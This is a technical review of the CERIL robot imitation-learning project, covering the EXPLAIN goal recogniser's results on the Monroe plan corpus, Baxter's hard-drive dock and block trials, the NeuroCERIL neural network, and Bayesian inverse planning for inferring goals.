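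Katz stopped EXPLAIN on 162 of the 5,000 plans because it was still running after ten minutes. According to Katz, the reconstructed states for these plans lacked the information needed to rule out most of the possible parameters. EXPLAIN finished the other 4,838 plans in an average of 20 seconds, and its covers included the true goal for 4,796 of them, or 99.1 percent. Counting the timeouts as failures lowers the rate to 95.9 percent.

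If the causes program is correct, the completeness theorem rules out the 42 misses. Katz examined a sample of them and attributed them to errors in the corpus. In one plan, a crew has to travel to the Henrietta dump to pick up traffic cones, but its truck goes to Pittsford Plaza, where the crew gets in and immediately gets out. The recorded actions don't achieve the recorded goal, so no correct explanation can connect the two. The supplement identifies at least two more plans with the same fault. Katz left the corpus unchanged because repairing it after seeing the results could have biased them.

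The 99.1 percent figure measures only whether the true goal appears somewhere in EXPLAIN's output, which often contained more than 1,000 explanations. Applying minimum cardinality left the true goal as the only remaining explanation in 3,898 of the 4,838 completed plans, about 81 percent, and left at most twelve explanations in 90 percent of them.

Minimum cardinality also never discarded the true goal, but it couldn't have on this corpus. Every plan comes from a single goal, so the true explanation always has one member, and no explanation can have fewer. Irredundancy couldn't discard it either, because removing its only member leaves nothing. The informative result for minimum cardinality is how often it left a single answer.

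### Comparing EXPLAIN with other recognisers

Katz lists EXPLAIN's score beside three earlier results on the same corpus, with a warning that they are hard to compare. The scores don't all measure the same thing:

| Method | Score | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| EXPLAIN | 99.1% | The exact goal appears anywhere in the output |
| Raghavan and Mooney | 98.9% | Partial credit when some parameters are wrong |
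| Tecuci and Porter | 99.8% | The name of the goal, without its parameters |
| Blaylock and Allen | 97.4% | The name of the goal, without its parameters |

EXPLAIN's criterion is stricter in that it requires every parameter to be correct. When Blaylock and Allen's method named the correct goal, it identified an average of only 41.4 percent of the parameters. But the three earlier methods made at most four predictions per plan, whereas EXPLAIN could make thousands. EXPLAIN's score also excludes the plans that timed out.

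The Monroe results allow a much harder test of EXPLAIN, in which it must return a single answer with every parameter correct within ten minutes. With minimum cardinality, it passed this test on 3,898 of the 5,000 plans, or 78 percent. The earlier scores don't show how the other methods would do on this test, so these figures can't establish which recogniser is best.

### When the answer is a sequence

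Recognising a single stored goal is also easier in one respect than explaining a demonstration, because CERIL has no stored intention for a whole job at the dock and has to explain it as a sequence of intentions. To reproduce this condition, Katz removed the highest goals from the Monroe knowledge base and ran the tests again. In the hospital example, the target became two goals, getting the person to Park Ridge and treating the person there.

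Removing the highest goals also limits planning. The Monroe rules contain two ways to provide someone with temporary heat: take the person to a shelter, or bring a generator to a building and turn on the heat. A system that watches a crew take someone to a shelter and infers the goal of providing heat could use a generator the next time if the road to the shelter were blocked. Without that goal in its knowledge base, the system can infer only that the crew wanted the person at the shelter.

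For the altered corpus, Katz took the items directly below the removed goal as the intended answer. In 2,139 plans, some other stored intention could explain part of that sequence, so the sequence was no longer top-level and the plan had no agreed right answer. He measured accuracy on the remaining 2,861 plans.

He compared seven criteria on both versions of the corpus. Besides minimum cardinality, irredundancy and minimum parameters, four of them use the covering trees:

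- Maximum depth prefers explanations with the longest causal chain from an intention down to an action.
- Minimax depth finds the shortest chain in each explanation and prefers the explanation in which that chain is longest.
- Minimum forest size prefers the fewest nodes in all the trees together.
- Maximum forest size prefers the most nodes.

An explanation counts as accurate here if the criterion keeps the true answer, whatever else it keeps.

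| Criterion | Original corpus | Altered corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum cardinality | 100% | 99.9% |
| Irredundancy | 100% | 100% |
| Maximum depth | 100% | 99.8% |
| Minimax depth | 100% | 100% |
| Minimum parameters | 93.1% | 95.2% |
| Minimum forest size | 23.0% | 22.2% |
| Maximum forest size | 43.5% | 82.6% |

These percentages exclude the plans in which EXPLAIN timed out or missed the true goal before any filtering. Katz's irredundancy filter compares pairs of covers, which is so slow that the filter finished within five minutes on only 3,397 plans of the original corpus and 2,470 of the altered one. The two criteria based on forest size are unsuitable. They also did badly on the robot demonstrations, where the smallest forest was right 45 percent of the time and the largest was never right, because the largest-forest criterion always selected the detour through the gripper.

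Irredundancy probably looks so good at keeping the true answer because it discards very little. On the altered corpus, minimum cardinality also became much less selective, leaving more than 100 explanations for 42.3 percent of the plans. The true answer can no longer be assumed to have one member, and many sequences of the same length differ only in their parameters.

Minimum parameters did much better at narrowing the choice. It left exactly one explanation for 56.9 percent of the altered plans, and at most 16 for 90.4 percent. It favours explanations whose parts concern the same things. For example, an explanation in which a work crew goes to the town of Mendon and clears a wreck on the road from Mendon to Rochester has three distinct values. If the crew goes to Mendon but clears a wreck between Hamlin and Rochester, there are four, and the trip to Mendon has no obvious connection with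 the wreck.

A robot has to act on one explanation. If minimum cardinality leaves more than 100 and only one is right, a random pick will be right less than 1 percent of the time. Minimum parameters is more selective, so it is a sensible choice in that case, even though it excludes the true explanation about 5 percent of the time. When every explanation is a single goal, minimum cardinality is the better choice, since it doesn't exclude the true explanation and usually leaves only one.

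CERIL's neural successor also usually prefers explanations with fewer parts. *NeuroCERIL* (2022) gives the example of three actions that could come from either two intentions in sequence or one intention alone, where the single intention is usually preferred. *An experimental study of criteria for hypothesis plausibility* (Tuhrim, Reggia and Goodall, 1991) compared such criteria on the diagnosis of brain damage. According to Katz, it also found minimum cardinality preferable to irredundancy.

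Katz suggests applying minimum parameters and then minimum cardinality, but he didn't test the combination. He also considers using probabilities, as Peng and Reggia did for diagnosis. Intentions may meet the conditions under which the smallest covers tend to include the most likely one, because any particular goal with particular parameters is rare, and each goal can be carried out in only a few ways. But the proof of this tendency applies to two layers of causes and effects without any order. The Monroe corpus also gives probabilities only for types of goal, with no figures for their parameters or for how often each goal leads to each sequence of steps. Inverse planning methods, which calculate how likely a person with a given goal would be to act as observed, need similar estimates.

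The results may also depend on how a programmer happened to write the knowledge base, as Katz acknowledges. In the four-event example, discard was the explanation with the fewest parameters because the bin is built into its definition. If the programmer had made the bin a parameter, as in "discard drive one in the bin", both explanations would have had four distinct values and tied.

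## What CERIL's robot trials show about generalisation

An explanation of a demonstration helps a robot only if it leads to a plan that works on a real dock. Katz therefore ran the complete system on Baxter in 44 trials, each based on a single demonstration. He wanted to know how quickly the robot could interpret and imitate a task, how often it failed, and at what point. He kept the tasks simple because he only meant to show that EXPLAIN could work in a real robotics application.

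### Forty-four trials

The dock trials covered four skills: discarding a faulty drive, replacing it with a spare from the top of the dock, replacing it with a working drive from another slot, and swapping a faulty drive with a working one. The group recorded two demonstrations of each skill in SMILE, with different starting states and sometimes different sequences of actions. Baxter imitated each of the eight demonstrations four times, for a total of 32 trials. A random procedure set the starting state of the dock, including the number and position of the spare drives, which slots were full and which lights were red.

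The other 12 trials used toy blocks. Baxter watched one demonstration each of "IL", "AI" and "UM", and built each pair of letters four times from random starting positions.

The robot carried nothing over from one trial to the next. When EXPLAIN left two equally short explanations, CERIL picked one arbitrarily, but both led to the same behaviour. Katz reports that manual inspection found a correct plan in all 44 trials, meaning one that would accomplish the demonstrated skill if the robot carried it out without error.

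The people who built the system judged the plans themselves, but these tasks leave little room for generous marking because it is easy to check whether a plan ends with the blocks in the shape of a U. A bigger limitation is the lack of variety, since all 44 plans came from 11 demonstrations in two small domains. If the trials were independent, 44 successes would rule out a failure rate above about 7 percent with 95 percent confidence, but only for the same tasks and kinds of scene.

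### Slips during execution

Baxter failed to complete three of the 32 dock trials. In one, it lined up a drive badly and the drive got stuck halfway into the slot. In another, it dropped a drive while passing it between grippers. In the third, its arm knocked over a drive on top of the dock.

The blocks were harder to handle because they are smaller than the drives, and a slightly misplaced block at the bottom makes the ones above it harder to place. Baxter succeeded in 97 percent of block moves, but completed only 87 percent of letters and 75 percent of whole trials. Small errors adding up over a long task would produce roughly this pattern. The demonstrations contain 8, 10 and 13 moves. If each move independently succeeds 97 percent of the time, a ten-move task succeeds $0.97^{10} \approx 74$ percent of the time.

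Katz argues that these failures are not a significant objection to CERIL, because he was mainly testing its reasoning and Baxter moves less accurately than more expensive robots. That is reasonable, but the plan also affects how often the robot fails, since every hand-off the planner adds is another chance to drop the drive. The planner's model treats each action as either certain to work or impossible, so the planner does not select for plans with fewer risky steps.

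### Five people try the same tasks

The group also checked whether people could learn such tasks from one demonstration. According to the University of Maryland's supplement, five people unfamiliar with the project watched SMILE videos and then worked with the real dock and blocks. Two videos showed someone replacing a damaged drive and swapping two drives. The other two showed "UM", one with a blue U and a red M and one with both colours in each letter.

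| Test | Successes | What differed from the demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Baxter, dock | 29 of 32 | Full slots, red lights, spare drives |
| Baxter, blocks | 9 of 12 | Starting positions of the blocks |
| People, dock | 9 of 10 | States of the drives not involved in the task |
| People, blocks | 8 of 10 | Starting positions, two extra blocks |

The figures for people include only successes after one viewing, which total 17 of 20 trials, or 85 percent. The participant in the remaining dock trial needed three viewings, and the participants in the remaining two block trials needed two.

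Baxter's overall rate was almost the same, at 86 percent (38 of 44), but the two rates measure different abilities. Baxter always had a correct plan but sometimes made mistakes carrying it out. The people had to follow and remember a video, whereas CERIL received a complete written list of events.

The dock test also required less generalisation from people than from Baxter. They replaced or swapped the same drives as in the video, while Baxter could face a red light at a different slot. The supplement calls its assessment of human generalisation "very limited". Five people made only 20 first attempts in total, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 97 percent. The results support the assumption that people can usually learn these tasks from one demonstration, but they can't show that CERIL generalises as well as people do.

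### Follow-up studies

Hauge, Katz and colleagues (2020), in *High-Level Motor Planning Assessment During Performance of Complex Action Sequences*, compared Baxter with twelve people at replacing a faulty drive. The demonstration had eight steps: open the drawer, press the switch, take out the faulty drive, discard it, pick up the spare, insert it, press the switch again, and close the drawer. Each person watched the same video before each of five attempts. An attempt succeeded if the spare replaced the faulty drive and the slot's light was off whenever a drive went in or out.

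The researchers compared each attempt with the demonstration by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence of actions into the other. Suppose one person picks up the spare drive, puts it on the table and picks it up again before inserting it. The two extra steps give a distance of 2, but the attempt succeeds. If another person forgets the first press of the switch, the distance is only 1, but the attempt fails because the light is still on when the drive comes out.

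Hauge and colleagues also tested people and the robot on a version of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack of disks between pegs. They found that missing steps were the most sensitive sign of failure across the two tasks. People reached the goal in many ways, while the robot's sequences were perfect or nearly perfect.

In this study, a sequence at the dock counted as perfect only if it was identical to the demonstration, which was also the shortest way to do the job. A robot that replayed the list of events would get a perfect score if the dock had not changed. Katz's trials are better evidence of generalisation because he changed the scene between demonstration and imitation.

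*NeuroCERIL* tests whether a neural network can explain demonstrations as CERIL did, using CERIL's knowledge base and a set of its demonstrations. It tests only the interpretation of demonstrations and includes no new robot trials. Both follow-up studies come from largely the same group as CERIL, so neither is an independent test.

### New scenes with the same goals

CERIL planned correctly for a new situation in each of the 44 trials. Baxter's goal was always one that the teacher had demonstrated, but the objects it had to handle, their positions and the movements it needed could change. The supplement's claim that the robot can generalise "to a limited extent" is suitably cautious.

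Even this claim does not cover every change of scene. Katz requires every object the teacher handled to have a counterpart in the new scene, so he does not expect the robot to imitate replacing a faulty drive when there is no spare. A technician might remove the faulty drive anyway, or go and find a spare. A robot would need a goal that was not in the demonstration to do either of these things.

### Reusing a learned skill

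CERIL came closest to a new task when it used the learned skill "discard bad drive" to explain a longer demonstration. It reused the skill only while interpreting what the teacher did, so the robot never had to work out how to combine the parts.

The new skill also didn't extend what the robot could do. Without it, the explanation would have six parts instead of four, but the planner would break both versions down into the same steps.

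A skill with several recipes would be more useful. Katz explains that if a teacher demonstrates the same skill in another way, CERIL can store the new sequence as an alternative. Suppose a second demonstration puts the bad drive on the table instead of in the bin. If the robot couldn't reach the bin during the longer task, it could use the table, even though no one had demonstrated the longer task that way. This would be a modest new combination, but Katz's example has only one recipe for the skill.

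It would be fairly simple to test CERIL directly on a new task. A teacher could demonstrate how to discard a faulty drive and, separately, how to put a spare into an empty slot, then ask for a dock with four working drives without demonstrating a replacement. Agostini and colleagues' box-moving robot could handle a very small version of this problem, because its planner searched for actions that would lead to a stated goal. CERIL's planner instead needs a list of intentions to carry out. If a person supplied "discard the faulty drive, then insert the spare", CERIL could probably do the job, but the person would already have worked out how to combine the two skills.

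### Knowledge and tests from the same group

The same group wrote CERIL's knowledge base for the dock and chose the tasks, so the stored intentions predictably suit the tests. These intentions include discarding objects, setting switches and a special hand-off for the drives.

Katz replies that the programmers deliberately stored no intention for a complete skill, so CERIL still had to construct the explanations. He also tested EXPLAIN on the Monroe emergency plans, which other researchers had written. These are good replies about interpretation, but the Monroe tests involved no planning or robot, so they do not show whether the complete system would work as well in a domain someone else designed.

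The trials would be more convincing evidence of generalisation if one group wrote the knowledge base and another then chose the tasks. The teachers should also come from outside robotics, since CERIL's main practical promise is that such people could teach a robot without programming it. Katz considers these experiments essential and left them to future work.

### No copying robot for comparison

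Katz's only comparison of CERIL with robots that copy movements is in his discussion of earlier research, where he argues that such systems are often brittle and limited to simple tasks. He did not train a policy to copy the actions in the same demonstrations, so the trials do not show how many of the 44 tasks a copying robot would have completed.

Beating a policy cloned from a single demonstration would prove little, because that policy would probably have done badly. A better comparison would keep CERIL's object matching and planner but leave out the inference of intentions. The system would replace the recorded objects' names with their counterparts' names, then pass the recorded events straight to the planner. This robot would still go to the drive beside the red light, because the matching step finds that drive. It would also still work out its own joint movements, because the recording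 does not contain any.

But the simpler robot would have to use the same hand as the teacher for each step, so it would fail at the swap. Inferring intentions therefore helps in some cases. In trials where Baxter could use the teacher's choice of hands, though, the simpler robot might have done just as well. Without comparing the two, we cannot tell how much of CERIL's success came from inferring intentions and how much from matching the objects.

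A comparison today should also include a policy trained on many tasks, such as π0.7, which adapted its movements to an unfamiliar robot.

### Missing events and missing intentions

CERIL also had a perfect record of every demonstration. Katz fairly replies that SMILE makes this realistic, but even a small gap in the record could change what CERIL infers. If the record of the teacher discarding a drive lacked the final release, CERIL could no longer infer "discard", because the core rules in Katz's appendix require both a movement and a release for putting an object down. CERIL could explain the grasp as an intention to get the drive into the left gripper, and would leave the movement to the bin as a recorded event. A robot following this explanation would carry the drive to the bin but not release it.

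CERIL also can't infer an intention that is missing from its vocabulary, but it may still produce an explanation that looks successful. For example, a teacher who discards two bad drives may want to remove every faulty drive, but CERIL's listed rules include no such intention, so it infers two separate discards.

In his closing discussion of limitations, Katz identifies three restrictions on the rules themselves:

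- **Order.** The steps in a rule have a fixed order. The Monroe knowledge base needs two rules for declaring a curfew, which differ only in whether the call to the police chief comes first or second.
- **Optional steps.** An intention has to cause every step in the rule. If a teacher sometimes leaves out a step, the programmer has to write another rule.
- **Shared steps.** Two intentions cannot cause the same step. Opening the drawer once may serve both to remove a drive and to insert another, but an explanation can't assign it to both.

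Katz suggests relaxing all three restrictions, which would let CERIL recognise more ways of carrying out the intentions it already has. To reduce the programming work, he also proposes that CERIL learn the effects of its actions by observing what changes after it moves, and learn new intentions from demonstrations. He had built neither when he ran the trials.

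## NeuroCERIL: causal explanation in a neural network

CERIL starts interpreting a demonstration only after the recording is complete, and then lists every explanation it can find. A person watching a colleague open the dock and reach for a drive can already guess what comes next, without holding thousands of alternatives in mind. Gregory Davis, Katz, Gentili and Reggia wanted a system that interprets events as they happen and needs a more realistic amount of memory. *NeuroCERIL* describes their system, which does this entirely with a neural network.

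They also wanted to show that a neural network could do this kind of reasoning. In 2020 the University of Maryland group considered existing neural methods, including deep learning, "simply not competitive" with conventional programs for planning and logical reasoning. Many researchers get around this by combining a neural network with an ordinary program that does the reasoning. Davis argues in the dissertation *A Neurocomputational Model of Causal Reasoning and Compositional Working Memory* that the program should be unnecessary, since brains reason without one.

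NeuroCERIL is a neural network, but it differs from a cloned policy in how it was made. The group wrote a program and stored it in the network's connections, instead of training the network on examples of demonstrations and their explanations.

### A symbol as a pattern

In a programmable neural network, each symbol is a pattern of activity across a group of neurons. *Tunable Neural Encoding of a Symbolic Robotic Manipulation Algorithm* (Katz, Davis and colleagues, 2021) explains how such a network stores and recalls a link between two symbols. A toy version with four neurons in each group is enough to show the arithmetic.

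NeuroCERIL looks up its causal rules by their first effect, so a grasp should bring to mind the intention to relocate an object. Let the pattern for "grasp" be $x = (1, 1, 1, 1)$ in one group and the pattern for "relocate" be $y = (1, 1, -1, -1)$ in another. A matrix $W$ holds the strengths of the connections from the first group to the second, and starts at zero. To store the link, the network changes $W$ once, by

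$$\Delta W = \frac{(y - Wx)\,x^{\top}}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of neurons in $x$. With $W$ at zero and $N = 4$, the result is

$$W = \frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 & 1 \\ -1 & -1 & -1 & -1 \\ -1 & -1 & -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

When "grasp" is active again, the second group receives $Wx = (1, 1, -1, -1)$, the pattern for "relocate". If "press" has the pattern $(1, -1, 1, -1)$, the same connections give zero, because the positive and negative terms cancel. The network can therefore store a link from "press" to "set-switch" in the same matrix without disturbing the first link.

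The term $y - Wx$ also lets the network replace a link. If "grasp" should now lead to a different intention, the update subtracts the old answer as it adds the new one. The update takes a single step, whereas ordinary training changes weights slightly over many examples.

Recall is exact when the patterns for different keys are orthogonal, like the two above. Otherwise the links interfere with one another, and the network cleans up the result using connections within a group. These connections store each pattern as an attractor, a stable state towards which nearby states move. Suppose the second group stores "relocate" with the matrix $yy^{\top}/4$, and one neuron has the wrong sign, giving $(-1, 1, -1, -1)$. Multiplying by the matrix gives $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, -\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$. All the signs are now right, and the neurons' activation function pushes the values back towards 1 and −1.

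If every connection were active all the time, the patterns would overwrite each other at once. Special gate neurons prevent this. Each connection $C$ has one gate for recall, $u_C$, and one for learning, $\ell_C$, and both are either 0 or 1:

$$v_r \leftarrow \sigma\Big(\sum_C u_C W_C v_q\Big), \qquad W_C \leftarrow W_C + \ell_C\, \Delta W_C$$

Here $v_q$ is the activity of the group at the start of a connection, $v_r$ is the activity of the group at its end, and $\sigma$ is the activation function. When the recall gate from "grasp" is open and the others are closed, the second group changes to "relocate" and the other groups stay the same. A program is a stored sequence of these gate settings, like the instructions a computer's processor follows to route data between its parts.

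### Rules with several steps

A rule also has to specify the order of its actions, and simple links from each action to the next can conflict when an action repeats. In one NeuroCERIL rule for swapping two objects, the teacher holds one of them in the air while relocating the other. The sequence is: grasp, move, relocate the other object, move, release. The first "move" leads to "relocate" and the second to "release", but a single link from "move" can lead to only one of them.

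Davis, Katz and colleagues, in *Compositional Memory in Attractor Neural Networks with One-Step Learning*, solve this with context patterns that switch off some of the neurons. If one context leaves on the first half of the "move" pattern and another leaves on the second half, each half can have its own link. A step from one symbol to the next then has four stages:

1. The context switches off part of the current pattern.
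2. The remaining neurons activate the matching part of the next pattern.
3. The network removes the context, and the attractor fills in the missing part.
4. The neurons settle at their full positive or negative values.

In *NeuroLISP*, Davis, Katz and colleagues used these branching links to build a network that runs programs in a version of LISP, a language long used in artificial intelligence. LISP stores both programs and data as lists. In the network, a list is a chain of cells, each with its own context, so the two occurrences of "move" in the swap rule stay distinct.

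NeuroCERIL extends this network with a way to store objects that have named properties, such as a hypothesis or a hard drive, and a way to recover from errors. If no stored rule begins with an event's type, the lookup fails and the program skips to its next step instead of crashing.

### Predicting the next action

NeuroCERIL's method is called hypothetico-deductive, a term from the study of scientific and medical reasoning. An observation suggests a hypothesis, the hypothesis implies what should happen next, and the next observation confirms it or doesn't. Four rules adapted from *NeuroCERIL* are enough to show the procedure:

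- Relocate can cause grasp, move, release.
- Open-drawer can cause grasp, move, release, if the object is the handle of a closed drawer.
- Swap can cause grasp, move, relocate, move, release.
- Swap can also cause relocate, relocate, relocate.

The teacher grasps drive one with the left hand, moves it to the bin and lets go.

| Event | Hypotheses and their next prediction | Shortest explanation so far |
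|---|---|---|
| Grasp | Relocate: move; swap: move | Grasp |
| Move | Relocate: release; swap: relocate | Grasp, move |
| Release | Relocate is complete; swap: another relocate | Relocate |

Three rules begin with a grasp, so the grasp suggests three intentions. NeuroCERIL drops open-drawer immediately because the grasped object is a drive, not a drawer handle. The other two rules predict that the same hand will move, and the next event confirms both predictions.

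The relocate hypothesis now predicts that the left hand will let go, while the swap hypothesis predicts that the teacher will relocate something else, which would have to begin with another grasp. When the left hand lets go, relocate is complete. The swap hypothesis stays in memory, but no later event will retrieve it, because NeuroCERIL stores each hypothesis under the moment and type of event it predicts.

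NeuroCERIL then treats "relocate drive one to the bin" like a directly observed event. This inferred event starts before the grasp and ends after the release. Under the fourth rule, it could be part of a swap, so NeuroCERIL predicts a second relocation. The demonstration ends without one, so the prediction is not confirmed.

At each moment in the recording, NeuroCERIL also keeps a pointer to the last part of the shortest explanation up to that point. After the release, the shortest explanation has three parts until relocate replaces all of them. At the end, NeuroCERIL follows the pointers backwards to recover the whole explanation.

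Checking the condition on open-drawer requires knowing whether a drawer was closed at a particular time. NeuroCERIL stores the whole scene at the start, and after that stores only what each event changes. To find the drawer's state at event nine, it looks for the latest change to that drawer before event nine, or uses the initial state if there was none.

### One explanation instead of thousands

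EXPLAIN would also find relocate for these three events, but only by testing every sequence of neighbouring entries in its table. NeuroCERIL tests a rule only after detecting the rule's first effect, and checks for the second effect only where the rule predicts it. This avoids many unnecessary checks when few rules begin with the same action. But almost every manipulation in CERIL's domain begins with a grasp, so one grasp can still match many possible intentions.

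The larger saving comes from NeuroCERIL solving an easier problem than EXPLAIN. EXPLAIN returns every top-level cover, while NeuroCERIL finds one short explanation without listing the others. A modified EXPLAIN could use its own table to do the same, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of prediction.

Keeping a single explanation has a cost for planning, because a planner that failed with it would have no second one to try.

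The published procedure also has a problem with ties, because a new explanation replaces the old one only if it is shorter. "Set switch one to off" is no shorter than the single press it explains, so the procedure, taken literally, would keep the press along with the teacher's choice of hand. *NeuroCERIL* nevertheless reports explanations equivalent to CERIL's shortest ones in all its tests, so the program may handle ties differently.

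NeuroCERIL shares EXPLAIN's assumption that nothing interrupts the steps of an intention. The group acknowledges that real tasks may interleave the work of two hands, and suggests relaxing the assumption in later work.

### Results on CERIL's demonstrations

On 11 demonstrations of the dock and block tasks, NeuroCERIL matched CERIL's shortest explanations in every case. These are some of the results:

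| Demonstration | Events | Intentions | Simulation steps | New stored patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a faulty drive | 10 | 4 | 490,085 | 250 |
| Replace it with a spare | 14 | 6 | 653,758 | 341 |
| Swap two drives | 16 | 8 | 668,889 | 357 |
| Stack "IL" | 24 | 8 | 1,224,377 | 591 |
| Stack "UM" | 39 | 13 | 1,975,927 | 945 |

The whole network updates once in each simulation step. The last column counts the attractors that the network formed while interpreting the demonstration, excluding those that hold the program and the causal rules.

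The perfect score shows that the network runs its program correctly on these inputs. It is weaker evidence that the network can infer intentions, because the group had already used the rules and most of the demonstrations for CERIL. The tests did not include the harder Monroe emergency plans.

NeuroCERIL's time and memory use grew roughly in proportion to the number of events, unlike CERIL's count of explanations. Every demonstration took between about 42,000 and 51,000 steps per event. But the longest test had only 39 events, and NeuroCERIL compares two explanations by following both back to the start of the recording. Longer demonstrations make these comparisons longer, so the time should eventually grow faster than the number of events.

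The network is also extremely slow. On a desktop computer with a graphics processor, a million steps took about 88 minutes and used 20.5 gigabytes of the processor's memory. At that rate, "UM" would take almost three hours, or about four minutes per event, whereas EXPLAIN needed less than a second. Although NeuroCERIL interprets events in the order they happen, it could not keep up with a teacher on that computer. According to Davis and colleagues, the underlying LISP network scales well on parallel hardware, which could reduce the gap.

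### How human is it?

The claim that NeuroCERIL reasons more like a person is based mainly on its procedure and its use of memory. For the demonstration with the spare drive, the researchers recorded when the network formed each pattern and when it last retrieved it. Most patterns, such as those for failed hypotheses, were useful only briefly. The number of patterns the network would still need later stayed fairly stable and never exceeded 20 percent of the total. The researchers compare this to human working memory, which holds information briefly while a person uses it.

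The comparison is suggestive, but 20 percent of 341 patterns is still 68. The researchers could identify the useful patterns only after the run, when they knew which ones the network had retrieved again. NeuroCERIL has no mechanism for forgetting the rest. It keeps temporary hypotheses in the same memory as its program and causal rules, so new patterns can gradually damage the old ones. The researchers proposed a separate short-term memory whose contents fade unless the network uses them, but had not built it.

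No people took part in the NeuroCERIL tests. *A Neurocognitive Approach to Robotic Cause-Effect Reasoning During Learning* (Gentili, Katz and Reggia, 2022), the project's final report to the US Office of Naval Research, describes experiments with people but compares the results with CERIL, not NeuroCERIL. With practice, people's action sequences improved and their mental workload fell. Workload fell much more slowly when the actions were hard to group into chunks. Possible measures of workload that the researchers derived from CERIL changed in a similar way. This is some evidence that people organise actions into larger intentions, as both systems do, but it says little about whether people reason with NeuroCERIL's procedure.

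### What the network learned

The papers on these networks often use "learn" to mean storing something in the connections in one step. NeuroCERIL learns its LISP interpreter, inference program and causal rules in this sense, not from data. Programmers wrote the causal knowledge as ordinary symbols, and the software converted each symbol into a pattern. Putting CERIL's reasoning into a neural network therefore doesn't reduce how much a person has to write for each new domain.

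On his university page, Davis describes a plan to convert both CERIL's inference and its planning to neural networks, but the published system stops once it has an explanation. No physical or simulated robot acted on its explanations, so the tests don't show that NeuroCERIL can generalise to a new scene, let alone a new task.

The group had built some of the missing parts separately. Davis and colleagues tested their memory network on a hierarchical planning problem. Katz and colleagues used an earlier programmable network, the Neural Virtual Machine, to control a simulated robot arm that rearranged stacks of up to seven blocks. The arm's program simply put every block on the table before building the new stacks, and the network carried this out as faithfully as a conventional program.

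The arm experiment also provides the best practical reason for putting a program in a network, which is that the program can improve with practice. The stored program sometimes failed because of physical accidents, such as the gripper lifting a neighbouring block along with the intended one. The researchers then let the network practise with rewards for success. This adjusted the connections that held the program, and performance improved without further instructions from a person. According to Gentili and colleagues, related networks learned to reverse a list from rewards alone, without a starting program. If the same approach worked for causal rules, a robot might correct mistakes in the rules its programmers wrote, but NeuroCERIL's tests did not include such practice.

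Gentili and colleagues next planned to extend CERIL to robots that work alongside people, for instance to assemble a device. Such a robot would have to alternate between interpreting, planning and acting while the person was still working. NeuroCERIL's procedure suits this better than EXPLAIN's because a robot could use an unfinished hypothesis to predict what the person will do next. It could then fetch a part the person will need. An ordinary program could run the same procedure without NeuroCERIL's four-minute wait for each event.

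Other researchers have kept working on symbolic programs in neural form. *Hey Pentti, We Did It!* (2025) presents a complete LISP built with a vector-symbolic architecture. This method represents a whole structure by combining the patterns of its parts into one new pattern. Davis and colleagues had avoided such methods because adding one item to a tree means recalculating the pattern for every larger branch that contains it. Their network only has to change the links, which matters for a system like NeuroCERIL that adds to its explanation after every event.

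## Inverse planning: inferring goals from imperfect behaviour

A causal rule in CERIL or NeuroCERIL either fits a sequence of events or doesn't, so neither system can recognise a failed attempt unless a programmer has stored it. In inverse planning, the observer instead ranks possible goals by the probability that a person with each goal would act as observed.

### Bayes' rule for goals

Suppose a technician has picked up a hard drive and wants either to throw it in the bin (goal A) or to set it down on top of the dock (goal B). After the observer has seen actions $a_1$ to $a_t$ in states $s_1$ to $s_t$, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each goal $g$:

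$$P(g \mid s_{1:t}, a_{1:t}) \propto P(g)\prod_{i=1}^{t} P(a_i \mid s_i, g)$$

The prior $P(g)$ is the probability of the goal before the technician moves. The observer multiplies it by the probability of each action under that goal, then scales the results so that they add up to one across all goals.

If the two goals start out equally likely, each has a prior of 0.5. The technician steps to the left, which has a probability of 0.8 under A and 0.3 under B, so the probability of A rises to $0.8/(0.8+0.3) \approx 0.73$. A second such step raises it to $0.64/(0.64+0.09) \approx 0.88$. B remains possible, and a few steps the other way would raise its probability again.

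The action probabilities come from a model of how people choose. A common one is the softmax rule:

$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{e^{-\beta C_g(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{-\beta C_g(s,a')}}$$

Here $C_g(s,a)$ is the cost of the lowest-cost route to the goal that begins with action $a$, and $\beta$ sets how reliably the person takes low-cost routes. At $\beta = 0$ the person acts at random, and at high values of $\beta$ they almost always take the best action.

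Suppose the technician can step left or forward. Stepping forward first would add two steps to the route to the bin. With $\beta = 0.69$, the left step is therefore four times as likely as the forward one, which gives the 0.8 above. Stepping left would add about 1.2 steps to the route to the top of the dock, so its probability is 0.3 if the technician is going there. With $\beta = 2$, a single left step would raise the probability of A to 0.92, because a technician who planned that carefully would rarely step left on the way to the dock.

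A planner calculates the costs for whatever layout it is given, so the predicted movements for the same goal change when the bin moves, and there is no need to store movements for each goal. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, used an inferred goal in this way to predict how an agent would act in a new situation or under new constraints. If the observer is still unsure of the goal, it can average the predictions, weighted by the probability of each goal. If goal A has probability 0.88 and the action probabilities are the same as before, the chance of a third step to the left is $0.88 \times 0.8 + 0.12 \times 0.3 \approx 0.74$.

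### Aliens in a maze

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compared this kind of calculation with human judgement. They built a quantitative model from the principle of rational action, which Gergely and colleagues had used to explain the head touch.

Sixteen people watched short animations of a dot moving around a grid of 17 by 9 squares. The experimenters told them that each dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of three marked places. A wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap in it. Each animation stopped before the alien arrived, and participants rated how likely each place was to be its goal. The experiment used 99 different clips.

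The researchers tested four models. In the simplest, the alien has one goal throughout and any detour is random noise. In the second, it can change goals, and in the third, it can visit a subgoal on the way. In the fourth, the goal is whatever the alien last moved towards, regardless of its earlier path.

The model in which goals can change fitted the participants' ratings best. Like those ratings, its predictions were split between two goals while the path so far was a short route to both, and strongly favoured one once the alien passed the wall and turned towards it. Its best-fitting settings were $\beta = 2$ and a 25 percent chance of a new goal after every step. At that rate, an alien would keep the same goal for ten steps only about 6 percent of the time, so the model gives recent steps much more weight than old ones.

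This is good evidence that, at least in a maze, people infer goals from movements and the layout roughly in line with Bayes' rule. But the experimenters had participants assume that the alien had a goal and gave them the list of possible goals, so the results cannot explain how people think of possible goals.

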